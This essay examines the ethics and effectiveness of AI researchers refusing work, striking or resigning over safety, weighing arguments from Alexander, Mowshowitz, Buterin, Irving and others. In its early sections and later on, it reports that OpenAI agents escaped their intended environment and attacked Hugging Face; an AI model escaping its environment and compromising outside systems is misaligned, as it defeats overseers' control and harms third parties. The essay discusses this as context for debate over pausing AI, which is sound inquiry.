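# The Ethics and Effectiveness of AI Researchers Collectively Refusing Work over Safety Concerns

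## What AI researchers can refuse, and how

In a collective refusal, several workers agree to stop doing one task, or to stop work entirely, because of the work's effects on others. Doctors and scientists did this long before AI workers did. Among people who build AI, it dates mainly from 2018, when Google employees organised against a military contract. In 2026 the debate widened to whether staff should stop building the most powerful models altogether.

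### The work and the fear of it

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their staff assemble huge collections of text, code and images and train a model on them using many thousands of specialised chips. They then train the model further to follow instructions and complete long tasks, test it, and sell access to it. The labs also want models that can do AI research themselves, which means, as noted in the newsletter Obsolete, that the researchers are working to make themselves unnecessary. For now, the labs need them badly enough to offer a few of them pay packages of up to a billion dollars.

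Capabilities work is the research and engineering that aims to make models more powerful. Safety work aims to make them controllable, secure and harmless. It includes alignment (trying to give a model the goals its makers intend), evaluation (testing what a model can and will do), monitoring, and responding to incidents. The two overlap, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. Anyone who proposes to stop capabilities work therefore has to say where it begins. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) allows for a company pause that halts only frontier training runs, or one that also halts small-scale capabilities research.

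In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, Grace and colleagues found that over half gave at least a 10% chance of AI leading to human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, as the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Fears inside the labs are often more specific. Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, feared the models the company would train next and a research process that might slip out of human direction, according to the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why have top AI researchers begun to defect from their own companies?"). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for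 someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the remark alongside an incident from the month before, in which OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Six forms of action

Staff who object can act in roughly six ways. The table lists them by how much participants usually sacrifice, from least to most.

| Form | What participants withhold | From whom | What would end it |
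|---|---|---|---|
| Internal dissent | Agreement, but no labour | Their managers | An answer they accept, or a decision to go further |
| Open letter | Public support, but no labour | The employer or government that the letter addresses | A grant of the request, or loss of interest |
| Selective refusal | Labour on one project or kind of work | The managers of that work | Cancellation of the project, or a transfer |
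| Walkout | All labour, for some hours or a day | The whole company | The time that participants fixed in advance |
| Strike | All labour, with no fixed end | The whole company | A concession, or the strikers' money running out |
| Mass resignation | All labour, for good | The whole company | Nothing, unless the company rehires on new terms |

Employees who dissent internally or sign open letters keep working, so they are not refusing in the strict sense. Dissent and letters still matter because refusals often start with them, and because an employer can learn from the signatures how many people might go further. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) recounts how, in April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Department of Defense. Employees can also use a letter to bypass their employer. In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab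 employees signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026).

Selective refusal means declining one project or kind of work while continuing the rest of the job. An engineer might keep improving a search engine but decline to work on targeting software. How much this affects the employer depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else, or an AI system, would do the refused work. Academics can refuse selectively too. In April 2018 fifty researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean technical university, because they believed that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. The obvious way for the university to end the dispute was to give an assurance, and Belfield records that it soon did.

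A walkout shows how many workers object, but not how long they would stay out. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment, not AI. Strikers stay out longer, lose pay and may lose their jobs. A bargaining strike ends when the employer grants a demand. A political strike aims at a government decision rather than the strikers' own terms of employment, so the company that bears the cost may be unable to give the strikers what they want. Hospital strikers commonly maintain emergency cover, the essential work that keeps third parties out of danger. If a lab's monitoring staff joined a strike, their absence would create a similar risk to third parties.

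People who resign give up their salary and any shares they would have earned by staying. 不懂经 notes that a company can also make leavers promise not to disparage it as a condition of keeping shares they have already earned. The first person to refuse is in the worst position. One remedy is a conditional pledge, a promise to stop work that takes effect only if a stated number of others make the same promise, so nobody resigns or strikes alone.

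The table's order is approximate. An engineer who refuses a project alone can damage their own career, while a one-day walkout with 20,000 colleagues does each participant very little harm.

### Exit and voice

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to "change, rather than escape from" what they object to (voice). Hirschman's formal theory dealt with consumers. Richard Freeman and James Medoff applied it to employees in 1984, according to *Employee Voice Before Hirschman*, which also finds a century of earlier writing on workers' voice that later scholars had overlooked.

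Employers listen to employees' objections partly because employees can leave. Workers have leverage to the extent that withdrawing their labour would hurt their employer. Belfield judged in 2020 that AI researchers had a good deal of leverage, because demand for them exceeded supply and replacements were hard to find. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had made a similar point in 2019, advising researchers to "vote with their feet". In a small survey of British technology workers, 16% of those in AI had already left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall.

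But researchers lose their leverage when they leave, because the company has already taken the loss and has no further reason to bargain with them. Non-disclosure agreements can then limit what they say in public. In selective refusals, walkouts and strikes, which fall between exit and voice, workers withdraw their labour but keep their jobs and can offer to resume work.

A resignation can still serve as voice if it is addressed to people outside the company. Coxon announced his departure in a public post about the risk of extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the post as viral. He gave up whatever influence he had inside Anthropic but reached far more people than any internal memo would have.

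### What refusers want

Researchers who refuse work may want a concession from the employer, such as a cancelled contract or an outside audit. They may want to avoid taking part in wrongdoing, whatever the employer does next. Or they may want to influence governments or the public, in which case the employer's response matters less.

If a colleague takes over the refused task the next morning, a researcher who hoped for a concession has failed, at least for now, because the employer has lost almost nothing. A researcher who wanted only to keep out of the work has still succeeded completely. If the aim was to warn the public, success depends mostly on whether people outside listened, and they may find a researcher who has given up a large salary easier to believe.

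The aims also call for different conduct. Researchers who want a concession do best to stay employed, state their terms and keep the option of quitting. Those who think the work is wrong have reason to stop at once, but they have much less to bargain with, since it would make no sense to offer to resume wrongful work in return for better pay. They could sensibly offer to resume once a safeguard had made the work acceptable, in which case they would also be seeking a concession. Researchers who want to persuade the public need attention, which a quiet transfer to another team will not bring.

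In practice, people mix these motives or have not worked them out. One departing researcher, quoted by 不懂经, described not wanting to take part, then resigning, then probably telling everyone, and having no idea what came after that. The researcher clearly wanted to avoid complicity, but had only a half-formed plan for telling the public and did not mention seeking a concession from the employer.

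### Whether it is really a strike

Proposals for a strike by AI researchers have circulated since at least 2023. In a typical version, capabilities researchers stop work whenever safety lags behind capabilities and return when it has caught up. One early objection was that these researchers would be asking for a transfer or resigning rather than striking. On this reasoning, an employer can end a strike over pay by paying more, but it cannot end a refusal to do capabilities work, because that work is the job and the safety research that would satisfy the strikers might take years even if nobody advanced capabilities in the meantime.

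The objection succeeds against the open-ended version. It has less force against narrower demands, because a lab does more than train ever stronger models. Irving proposes a pause in which a company moves capabilities staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. He is writing about company decisions, not strikes, but managers who could adopt such a plan could also agree to it if their staff demanded it. Axios reports one partial pause, in which OpenAI suspended parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped. Because OpenAI was responding to an incident, this is weak evidence that a lab would do the same under pressure from its own employees while competitors kept training.

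The word "strike" fits a stoppage with a demand that somebody can grant. Researchers who stop work until their lab accepts an outside audit are on a bargaining strike. If they stop until a legislature acts, the strike is political. Researchers who will not build a system on any terms are engaged in collective refusal. Calling this a strike wrongly suggests that they intend to resume the work. Strikers need a fund to support them for some weeks, whereas people who have stopped for good need other jobs.

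### Refusing a danger and refusing a use

Some researchers refuse work because of what a customer will do with a model, for instance under a military or surveillance contract. Others refuse because they expect the model itself to be dangerous, whoever buys it. Both motives appear among the eight former lab employees New York magazine interviewed in October 2026. According to a summary by 不懂经, some feared a loss of control, some objected to military work, and others thought research on unemployment and social change would go better outside the companies.

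When researchers object to a particular use of their work, they can usually demand something their employer can grant, because a company can drop one contract and continue its other business. Selective refusal suits these cases well. Refusal over catastrophic risk, however, involves most of the daily work of capabilities staff. It also rests on a forecast about which well-informed colleagues disagree, whereas objections to a contract concern an existing agreement, though the company may keep its terms secret.

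Competition also works differently in the two cases. If a company declines a weapons contract and a rival takes it, the first company's staff have at least kept their own work out of the weapon. Researchers whose lab stops training avoid complicity too, but if a rival builds an equally dangerous system, they are exposed to it along with everyone else. Their refusal gains nothing in safety unless it delays the rival or persuades somebody.

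### Four views

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander coined the term SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for a position he opposes in the dispute over catastrophic risk. Under SURA, those building dangerous AI should stop without waiting for others and say publicly why. His definition, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, covers companies, countries and individual employees, including both safety and capabilities staff. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin says that for someone at a lab, it amounts to leaving at once and then explaining their concerns to the world's media and governments.

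The first view is SURA or something close to it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, advocated it in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), where he urged researchers he had trained to leave. The second view is that safety-minded staff do more good by staying. In a reply that Ben Pace quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander ranks a mutual pause first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second, but he also wants careful people in the leading labs in case both fail. The third view is that staff should keep their jobs, organise, and bargain for a right to refuse particular work. This became more practical when Google DeepMind's UK employees voted to unionise in May 2026, as Obsolete reported. The fourth view is that elected governments and other accountable institutions should decide such questions, rather than a small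 group of highly paid specialists withholding their labour.

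## The case for refusing to build and saying why

### The burden of proof

People who hold the SURA view start by placing the burden of justification on those who keep building. Mowshowitz writes that anyone who goes on building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason". Jacob Coxon set a stricter standard in his resignation statement from Anthropic, reprinted in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that rushing to solve alignment "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He also thought that no private company should launch such a gamble.

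The argument has four premises:

1. The project has some probability of killing a very large number of people, most of whom have not agreed to the risk.
2. The researcher's work helps the project along.
3. Nobody may help to impose such a risk without a reason strong enough to match it, and the reason must be stronger the likelier and larger the harm.
4. The researcher has no such reason.

If all four are true, the researcher should stop. The duty to say why rests separately on the fact that people cannot object to a danger they have not heard of.

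Lab leaders can accept the third premise. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be safe to build. They disagree with SURA about the fourth premise. By Coxon's account, people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. Scott Alexander's "Against SURA" defends a more careful version of that argument. A junior researcher might instead dispute the second premise, because the lab would build the same model without them.

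*OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) reports that some current researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic believe AI has crossed a critical threshold and that all training of new models should halt. The article summarises findings from Axios, which interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

### What the probability changes

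Estimates of the danger vary enormously. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within a decade, in a post that Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, quotes. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, regard extinction as the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. They also quote two estimates from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, one of 10% within twenty years and one of more than 50%. At the other extreme, Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic path to extinction for at least three years. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.)

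A rough calculation shows how much these differences matter. It assumes a world of 8 billion people, 60 million of whom die each year. It also assumes, very generously to the builders, that a successful superintelligence would immediately end all death, and that a long enough delay would remove the danger entirely. The last column gives the longest delay that would still save lives on balance.

| Believed chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people now alive | Longest delay worth accepting |
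|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | About 16 months |
| 10% | 800 million | About 13 years |
| 50% | 4 billion | About 67 years |

If the risk is 1%, a researcher who expects benefits on this scale and doubts that a year's delay would make AI much safer has a defensible reason to continue. At 10%, continuing is much harder to defend, because the researcher would have to believe that safety needs more than a decade of extra work or that no delay is achievable. At 50%, almost no plausible benefit to people now alive could justify going ahead while a safer route existed. If the benefits were more modest, the delay worth accepting would be longer at all three levels of risk.

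The calculation leaves out future generations. Including them strengthens the case for delay, unless a pause would become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) fears that it would, because a pause would frighten investors and probably bring on a long AI winter. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks a very long halt is unlikely and that too much regulation would do tiny harm compared with too little. Grace's view seems more plausible, since such a valuable technology would attract investors again.

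All this concerns what humanity should do, but a single researcher does not choose between building and delay. The important question for the researcher is how much their own departure would change the risk. If leaving lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, but it would lose as many if a careless successor took over and raised the chance by the same amount.

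A higher probability therefore makes the choice more important but not always clearer. In a discussion of *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an earlier forum post urging lab staff to quit, one commenter put the risk above 50% and still argued for staying. The commenter wrote that a replacement would probably be almost as good at capabilities work and would care far less about the danger. Defenders of the burden-of-proof argument can answer this only by showing that leaving does more good than staying, or that some work is wrong to do even when someone else would do it.

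Today's capabilities work brings dangerous models closer, which is a reason to refuse now even if, as Decker estimates, nothing can go badly wrong for three years. Mowshowitz counts this among the main arguments for stopping, because racing leaves less time for safety research.

### Mowshowitz on the next resignation

Alexander divides the possibilities into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. He thinks SURA harms Plan C by weakening the more careful labs in a race that will go on anyway. In his reply of 2 November 2026, Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is the best outcome, that it will probably not happen, and that many routes to survival run through Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point.

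He denies that refusals are therefore harmful. Plan C would suffer if every careful employee left, but nobody is deciding for all of them at once, and a few more departures could help or harm it. He expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C on balance. He also accepts that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but sees no reason why each person or organisation must do so.

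Alexander had listed assumptions that he thought SURA depended on: that alignment is close to hopeless under race conditions, that racing is evil in itself, that it wastes time, and that people who quit raise awareness. Mowshowitz replies that SURA might still be right even if all of these were false, because the list is incomplete. He is very uncertain about the first. On the second, he says he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but that building something that might kill everyone looks evil by that standard.

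Mowshowitz's defence is persuasive, but it doesn't justify the demand Alexander attacked, which was that every safety-minded employee quit, even at a lab better than its rivals. His argument is about the next few resignations, so it cannot support a rule for everyone. It leaves room for some people to stay, and he appears content with that.

Irving also thinks Alexander argued against too weak a proposal, and offers a stronger one, in which a company pauses alone. That company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and training runs, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. Neither proposal requires a permanent stop regardless of what others do.

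### Buterin on a rule for everyone

Vitalik Buterin's essay of 28 November 2026 rests on a different principle, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He takes much of his case from Alexander's own earlier writing on symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A symmetric weapon, such as violence, works equally well whether its user is right or wrong, while an asymmetric one, such as honest debate, works better for people who are right.

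In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the safety-minded companies first race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they pause together, or the leading company pauses alone, to work only on making one system safe. They release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin considers this functionally the same as an openly nationalist plan to win the race. In both, people who consider themselves the good side accelerate so that the bad side cannot get there first.

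Any lab or country can reason this way, including those the careful labs most fear, so the plan is a symmetric weapon. A researcher who stops and explains the danger relies mainly on persuasion, which should work better if the danger is real. Buterin traces the appeal of Plan C to a shift in Bay Area AI circles from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. He also warns that the plan could create mistrust among the safety-minded labs, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026).

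EconoTimes' *Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that Buterin's own alternative includes open access to models, widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. Someone could accept his objection to racing but reject this programme, for instance because they think freely downloadable models are dangerous too. Buterin claims only medium confidence in any of it.

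The weakness in Pace's principle is that a rule can be excellent when everyone follows it and disastrous when only scrupulous people do. Alexander makes this objection using the example of Ukraine, saying that war is evil but he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace responds by imagining that drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should then reward the citizens or arrest them too.

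The right comparison depends on whether the careful lab's product endangers everybody. Ukraine's defence does not threaten to destroy the world if it goes wrong. But Hubinger wrote that Anthropic is trying its best and has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Pace's comparison is closer as long as that is true.

### What a resignation tells the public

When insiders warn of extinction from AI but keep building it, a common response, according to Coxon, is to ask why people who truly believed this were still building it. Thompson (2026) devoted an essay, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, to the same question. One easy answer is that the insiders do not mean it, so by continuing to work, researchers may lead the public to think the risk is small, whatever they say in interviews.

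A refusal is harder to explain away when the person refusing gives something up. As Antonin recounts, Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. By contrast, the people who signed the July 2026 letter to the US government, the subject of ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), took some risk but did not have to give up their jobs or shares.

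The difference matters because people can sign a letter for many reasons. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a given researcher privately considers the danger grave. Suppose also that 60% of worried researchers would sign a letter, but so would 30% of the others, out of solidarity or to keep up appearances. A signature should raise the outsider's estimate to 33%. Now suppose that 5% of worried researchers would resign at great personal sacrifice and give the danger as their reason, but only one in 400 of the others would. A resignation should raise the estimate to 83%. These figures are invented, but a resignation is stronger evidence than a signature whenever insincere people are much less willing to make that sacrifice.

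The same arithmetic weakens the other half of the argument. If 95% of worried researchers would stay anyway, one person's decision to stay is almost no evidence, and lowers the outsider's estimate only from 20% to about 19%. The total number of departures is more informative. Among a thousand worried researchers, a 5% rate would produce fifty resignations, so an outsider who sees three might reasonably conclude that far fewer than a thousand are worried. This is a reason to refuse together, since one resignation shows only what one person believes.

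A resignation is also evidence only of sincerity. People give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs, so Coxon's sacrifice does not show that his forecast is right. Employees can also give credible testimony without quitting. Hubinger publicly confirmed Coxon's account while still employed at Anthropic, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes a series of similar warnings from people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Employees who criticise their employer by name also take a risk, and they can continue to report what happens inside the company. But these warnings followed Coxon's resignation, which may have made it easier for others to speak.

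Coxon's case does not fit the theory neatly. His announcement drew more than 115 million views, by Antonin's count, but other researchers had quit over safety before him without a similar response. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference to timing. OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, and the company's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem had just shown how powerful its models were, so people outside the industry were ready to listen. The July letter came before the Navier–Stokes result, so comparing the responses to the letter and the resignation cannot separate the effect of personal sacrifice from that of timing.

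Some critics were not persuaded. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes how, within weeks, social media accounts were accusing former employees and others who warned about AI of taking part in a paid influence campaign. Johnston found industry insiders and political groups promoting the accusation. Giving up shares is a good answer to the charge that former employees are talking up a company's value, but it does little to answer the charge that somebody else is paying them.

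### Whether a small, replaceable part counts

A large lab can usually replace one engineer, and most engineers contribute only a small part of any model. If the result would have been the same without them, it is not obvious what they are responsible for.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George, a chemist who badly needs work, can take a job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare. If he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences matter, he should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George as a mere channel for outcomes and ignores his special responsibility for his own actions. The example explains why a decent person might refuse, though it does not prove that accepting would be wrong.

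In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too slight to notice. Together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. An engineer therefore cannot escape responsibility merely because their share of the work is tiny.

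Replaceability is a harder problem for this approach. Parfit asked whether the victims would have been spared if everyone in the group had acted differently. If one lab's entire staff quit and a rival then built an equally deadly system, the victims would not have been spared, but they might well have been if the staff of all the labs had refused. On this reasoning, the responsible group extends across the industry, and its members would have to refuse together to meet their responsibility.

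Christopher Kutz offers a firmer answer in *Complicity* (2000). He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made much difference. Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint act are accountable for what the group does, however little their own part changes the outcome. This applies to the replaceable engineer. It probably also applies to the alignment researcher who helps make a frontier model usable, which is consistent with SURA's demand that safety staff leave too. The argument fits weapons contracts more closely, since the staff there knowingly help a customer use force. Nobody at a frontier lab intends extinction, so researchers who help build a dangerous model would be complicit in recklessness rather than in killing.

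The best reply from those who would keep building accepts that they are complicit but denies that this settles the matter. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on factors such as how bad the wrong is, what the contributor knows and how essential the contribution is. They also hold that contributing to a wrong can sometimes be the right choice. One of their cases is aid to refugee camps after the Rwandan genocide, where agencies that fed the refugees also sustained the killers living among them. A safety researcher could claim to be in a similar position.

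This account seems better, but it helps fewer people than it first appears to. Aid workers could point to refugees who would have starved without them, but capabilities researchers who say only that someone else would do the job have not identified any good they do by staying. They have shown that refusing might achieve little, not that they have a good reason to take part. The excuse is also weakest for the most sought-after researchers, because labs find them hardest to replace.

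One objection is that quitting is itself irresponsible. 不懂经 draws it from the sociologist Bruno Latour's reading of *Frankenstein*, in which the scientist's real crime was abandoning his creature after making it. On this view, a researcher who resigns abandons the AI they helped build to the market. The objection has more force against someone who leaves quietly for a better job than against someone who leaves to warn people, and it isn't a reason for anyone to help build the next model.

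### A strike across the labs

In November 2026, Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, proposed a joint refusal of the kind Parfit's reasoning favours. Technical researchers at all the major labs, ideally including those in China, would stop work at the same time for between two weeks and a month. Abu Baker would also like independent researchers and those in governments and non-profits to join, because they too keep the industry running. A few thousand people might be enough.

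The strikers would demand meaningful progress towards an international framework for a pause, with clear objectives. During the strike, they would put all their effort into policy, lobbying and advocacy. If governments and chief executives made no progress, they would risk further strikes.

Abu Baker thinks the next 6 to 12 months may be researchers' last chance to use their leverage. Alignment research is not on track, governments show no interest in slowing down, and company leaders face intense commercial pressure. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and once AI systems do most of the work, researchers will have little labor left to withhold. It is hard to dispute that their leverage will shrink, though the 6-to-12-month estimate is a guess.

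Abu Baker also argues that American labs could stop for a month without losing their lead over China. A commenter corrected the first version of this argument, which misdescribed a well-known forecast, but the commenter's comparison supports the main point. A leading Chinese model released in October 2026 scored about as well as American models had six months earlier. A month's stoppage would use up part of that lead if Chinese researchers kept working.

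The plan is a political strike with a time limit. Unlike under SURA, nobody stops unilaterally, and everyone expects to come back. A researcher convinced by the burden-of-proof argument could join, but could hardly return after a month if nothing had changed. Each striker's lost pay would be weaker testimony than Coxon's lost shares, but thousands of strikers would show that the fear was common. A conditional pledge could help recruit them.

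"Meaningful progress" is a vague demand, so the strikers might disagree about whether they had won. The labs also could not grant it by themselves. Abu Baker admits that participants would take personal risks and hopes that large numbers, good faith and the chief executives' own support for slowing down would reduce those risks, but does not mention a strike fund or legal protection.

Abu Baker offers all this as an idea, not a confident proposal, and asks readers to point out its flaws. One likely flaw is the suggestion that a strike would have considerable effect even if only safety and alignment staff joined, because alignment is a bottleneck for capabilities. Until that bottleneck slowed the labs down, capabilities staff would keep training models with fewer people checking them, which the strikers themselves would consider more dangerous.

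## The case for staying and working from inside

Scott Alexander's case against SURA is a broader version of the worry about a strike by safety staff alone. He thinks that if careful people and companies withdraw from AI, careless ones will finish building it.

"Against SURA", published in autumn 2026, attributes to its opponents the view that companies and countries have a duty to stop even if they expect everyone else to carry on. It objects that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

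Scott Alexander does not object to pauses in themselves. In *Open Thread 427* of his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, he complained that debates on pausing AI had mostly stalled because people falsely claimed that a pause has to be unilateral.

### What plan C requires

A global pause (plan A) and futures without one (plan C) call for different preparations. In Mowshowitz's summary of Alexander, plan A benefits from public alarm, well-informed politicians and technology to detect cheating, while plan C benefits from people inside the companies who worry about alignment. Alexander wants to prepare for both and believes SURA makes even plan A less likely. This might happen if, for example, politicians no longer heard from people inside the industry who wanted a pause.

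Under plan C, a careful company uses its lead to make its model safe. If it is three months ahead, it can spend three months working only on safety, without making the model more powerful. Alexander, as quoted by Vitalik Buterin, would have it hold the model back until "the last possible moment". In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic is already following a version of this plan. CA23 believes the company will race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, spend its lead on alignment research, and then let AI improve itself rapidly in the hope of taking some decisive step that secures the world. CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed, but also one of very few complete plans for reaching lasting safety.

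The plan depends heavily on the size of the lead, and CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use. Suppose, as a simplified example with invented figures, that a careless lab would build dangerous AI in 24 months if the careful lab left the race. If the careful lab stays, competition brings that date forward to 18 months, but the careful lab builds it slightly earlier and uses the extra time for safety work on the finished model. The last column shows how valuable each of those final months must be, compared with a month of ordinary safety research today, for the plan to break even.

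| Lead at the end | Ordinary months of safety research | Months of work on the finished model | Value needed per final month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17 | 1 | 7 ordinary months |
| 3 months | 15 | 3 | 3 ordinary months |
| 6 months | 12 | 6 | 2 ordinary months |

The final months are probably worth more, because researchers can test their methods on the system they need to make safe. They could plausibly be worth twice as much, but seven times is harder to believe. However, the comparison undervalues plan C in one respect, because it assumes the careless lab would use whatever safety research existed. If that lab would ignore most of the research, having a careful lab in front at the end matters far more than the number of months.

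### Who would be left

People who resign over safety are usually more worried than their colleagues. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 technical staff are worried, 100 of them resign, and only 10 of the 100 replacements share their concern. The share of staff who are worried falls from 30% to 21%. The change could be much larger in a small safety team. Managers who hear fewer complaints might also hire fewer alignment researchers.

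The selection argument depends on replacements being less worried than the people who leave, and on the share of worried staff affecting what the lab does. Replacements probably would be less worried, especially if SURA became an accepted norm, since worried people would then resign and also stop applying. It is less clear that the lab would behave differently. It might have the same managers, investors and training schedule with 21% of its staff worried as with 30%, and it might make slower progress while it replaced the people it had lost.

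Anthropic ought to be the best example of careful staff keeping a lab careful, because it selects altruistic people and few of them leave, according to Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh joined in October 2024 and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. He quit about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

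Zarkesh found that intelligent, well-meaning people who share the same biases have trouble noticing them, and he did not realize how much of his own reasoning was motivated until he had left Anthropic. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) ("Departed Anthropic researcher: Amodei and Altman might as well sit down for a proper talk"), he called the culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there. If he is right, a lab can be full of worried people who do little to restrain it. But this is one person's account, and employees who grew more confident in Anthropic had no reason to write such a letter.

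### Handing over the lead

The competition argument is about whole companies. In Decker's version, a company makes AI safer by taking costly steps, such as monitoring a model more closely during training or delaying when something looks risky. It can take these steps only if it has some market power and a lead over at least the trailing companies. If the leading companies paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take greater risks.

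In his reply to Buterin, which Pace reproduces, Alexander defends the same idea with analogies. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but does not think one country should disarm while its enemies keep theirs. He thinks both main American parties are bad but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, so he would not ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race and let the Republicans win.

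Pace changes the nuclear example so that firing more than 100 warheads would cause human extinction. One country is secretly building an arsenal to threaten everyone with extinction and seize power, and another is racing to do the same first. Pace asks whether a government that had foiled the first country should reward the second or punish it too. His version is closer to what SURA's supporters fear, since the weapon would also kill its owners. But he puts the reader in the position of a government strong enough to stop both countries, and no lab employee has that power.

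The competition argument succeeds only if the careful lab is safer than its rivals in ways that matter, the rivals are unwilling to slow down, and the careful lab uses its lead to improve safety when the time comes. There is some evidence that Anthropic is safer. Even CA23 calls its models obviously better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday use, although good everyday behaviour is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

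Zarkesh challenges the assumptions about rivals and about how Anthropic will use its lead. People who believe that Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that might cause the company to fall behind. He also argues that Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers stronger models to learn from, and pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself.

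He also thinks that Anthropic has an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors, because it justifies its speed largely by saying that it cannot trust them to lead. Its employees have the same incentive, because any who come to think better of OpenAI must also consider that their own work may have done harm.

Zarkesh sees a sign that rivals might cooperate in OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Labs guard these figures because they show how fast their models are improving, but OpenAI released them without any promise that others would follow. Labs could use such figures to agree on a pace of development. Zarkesh admits that they are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits its competitive position.

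His argument means that employees shouldn't rely on Anthropic's own assessment of its competitors. That assessment may still be right, since a company can have a motive for distrusting people who really are untrustworthy. Employees could test it by talking to people at other labs, as Zarkesh did after he left.

### Irving's conditional pause

In his reply of 3 November 2026, Irving says that Alexander admits, far into his post, to attacking a strawman. Under Irving's own plan, a lab pauses alone, reassigns its capabilities staff, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. The lab also invites other companies and countries to help strengthen its definition of a pause, so that the definition gradually becomes compatible with what they are doing.

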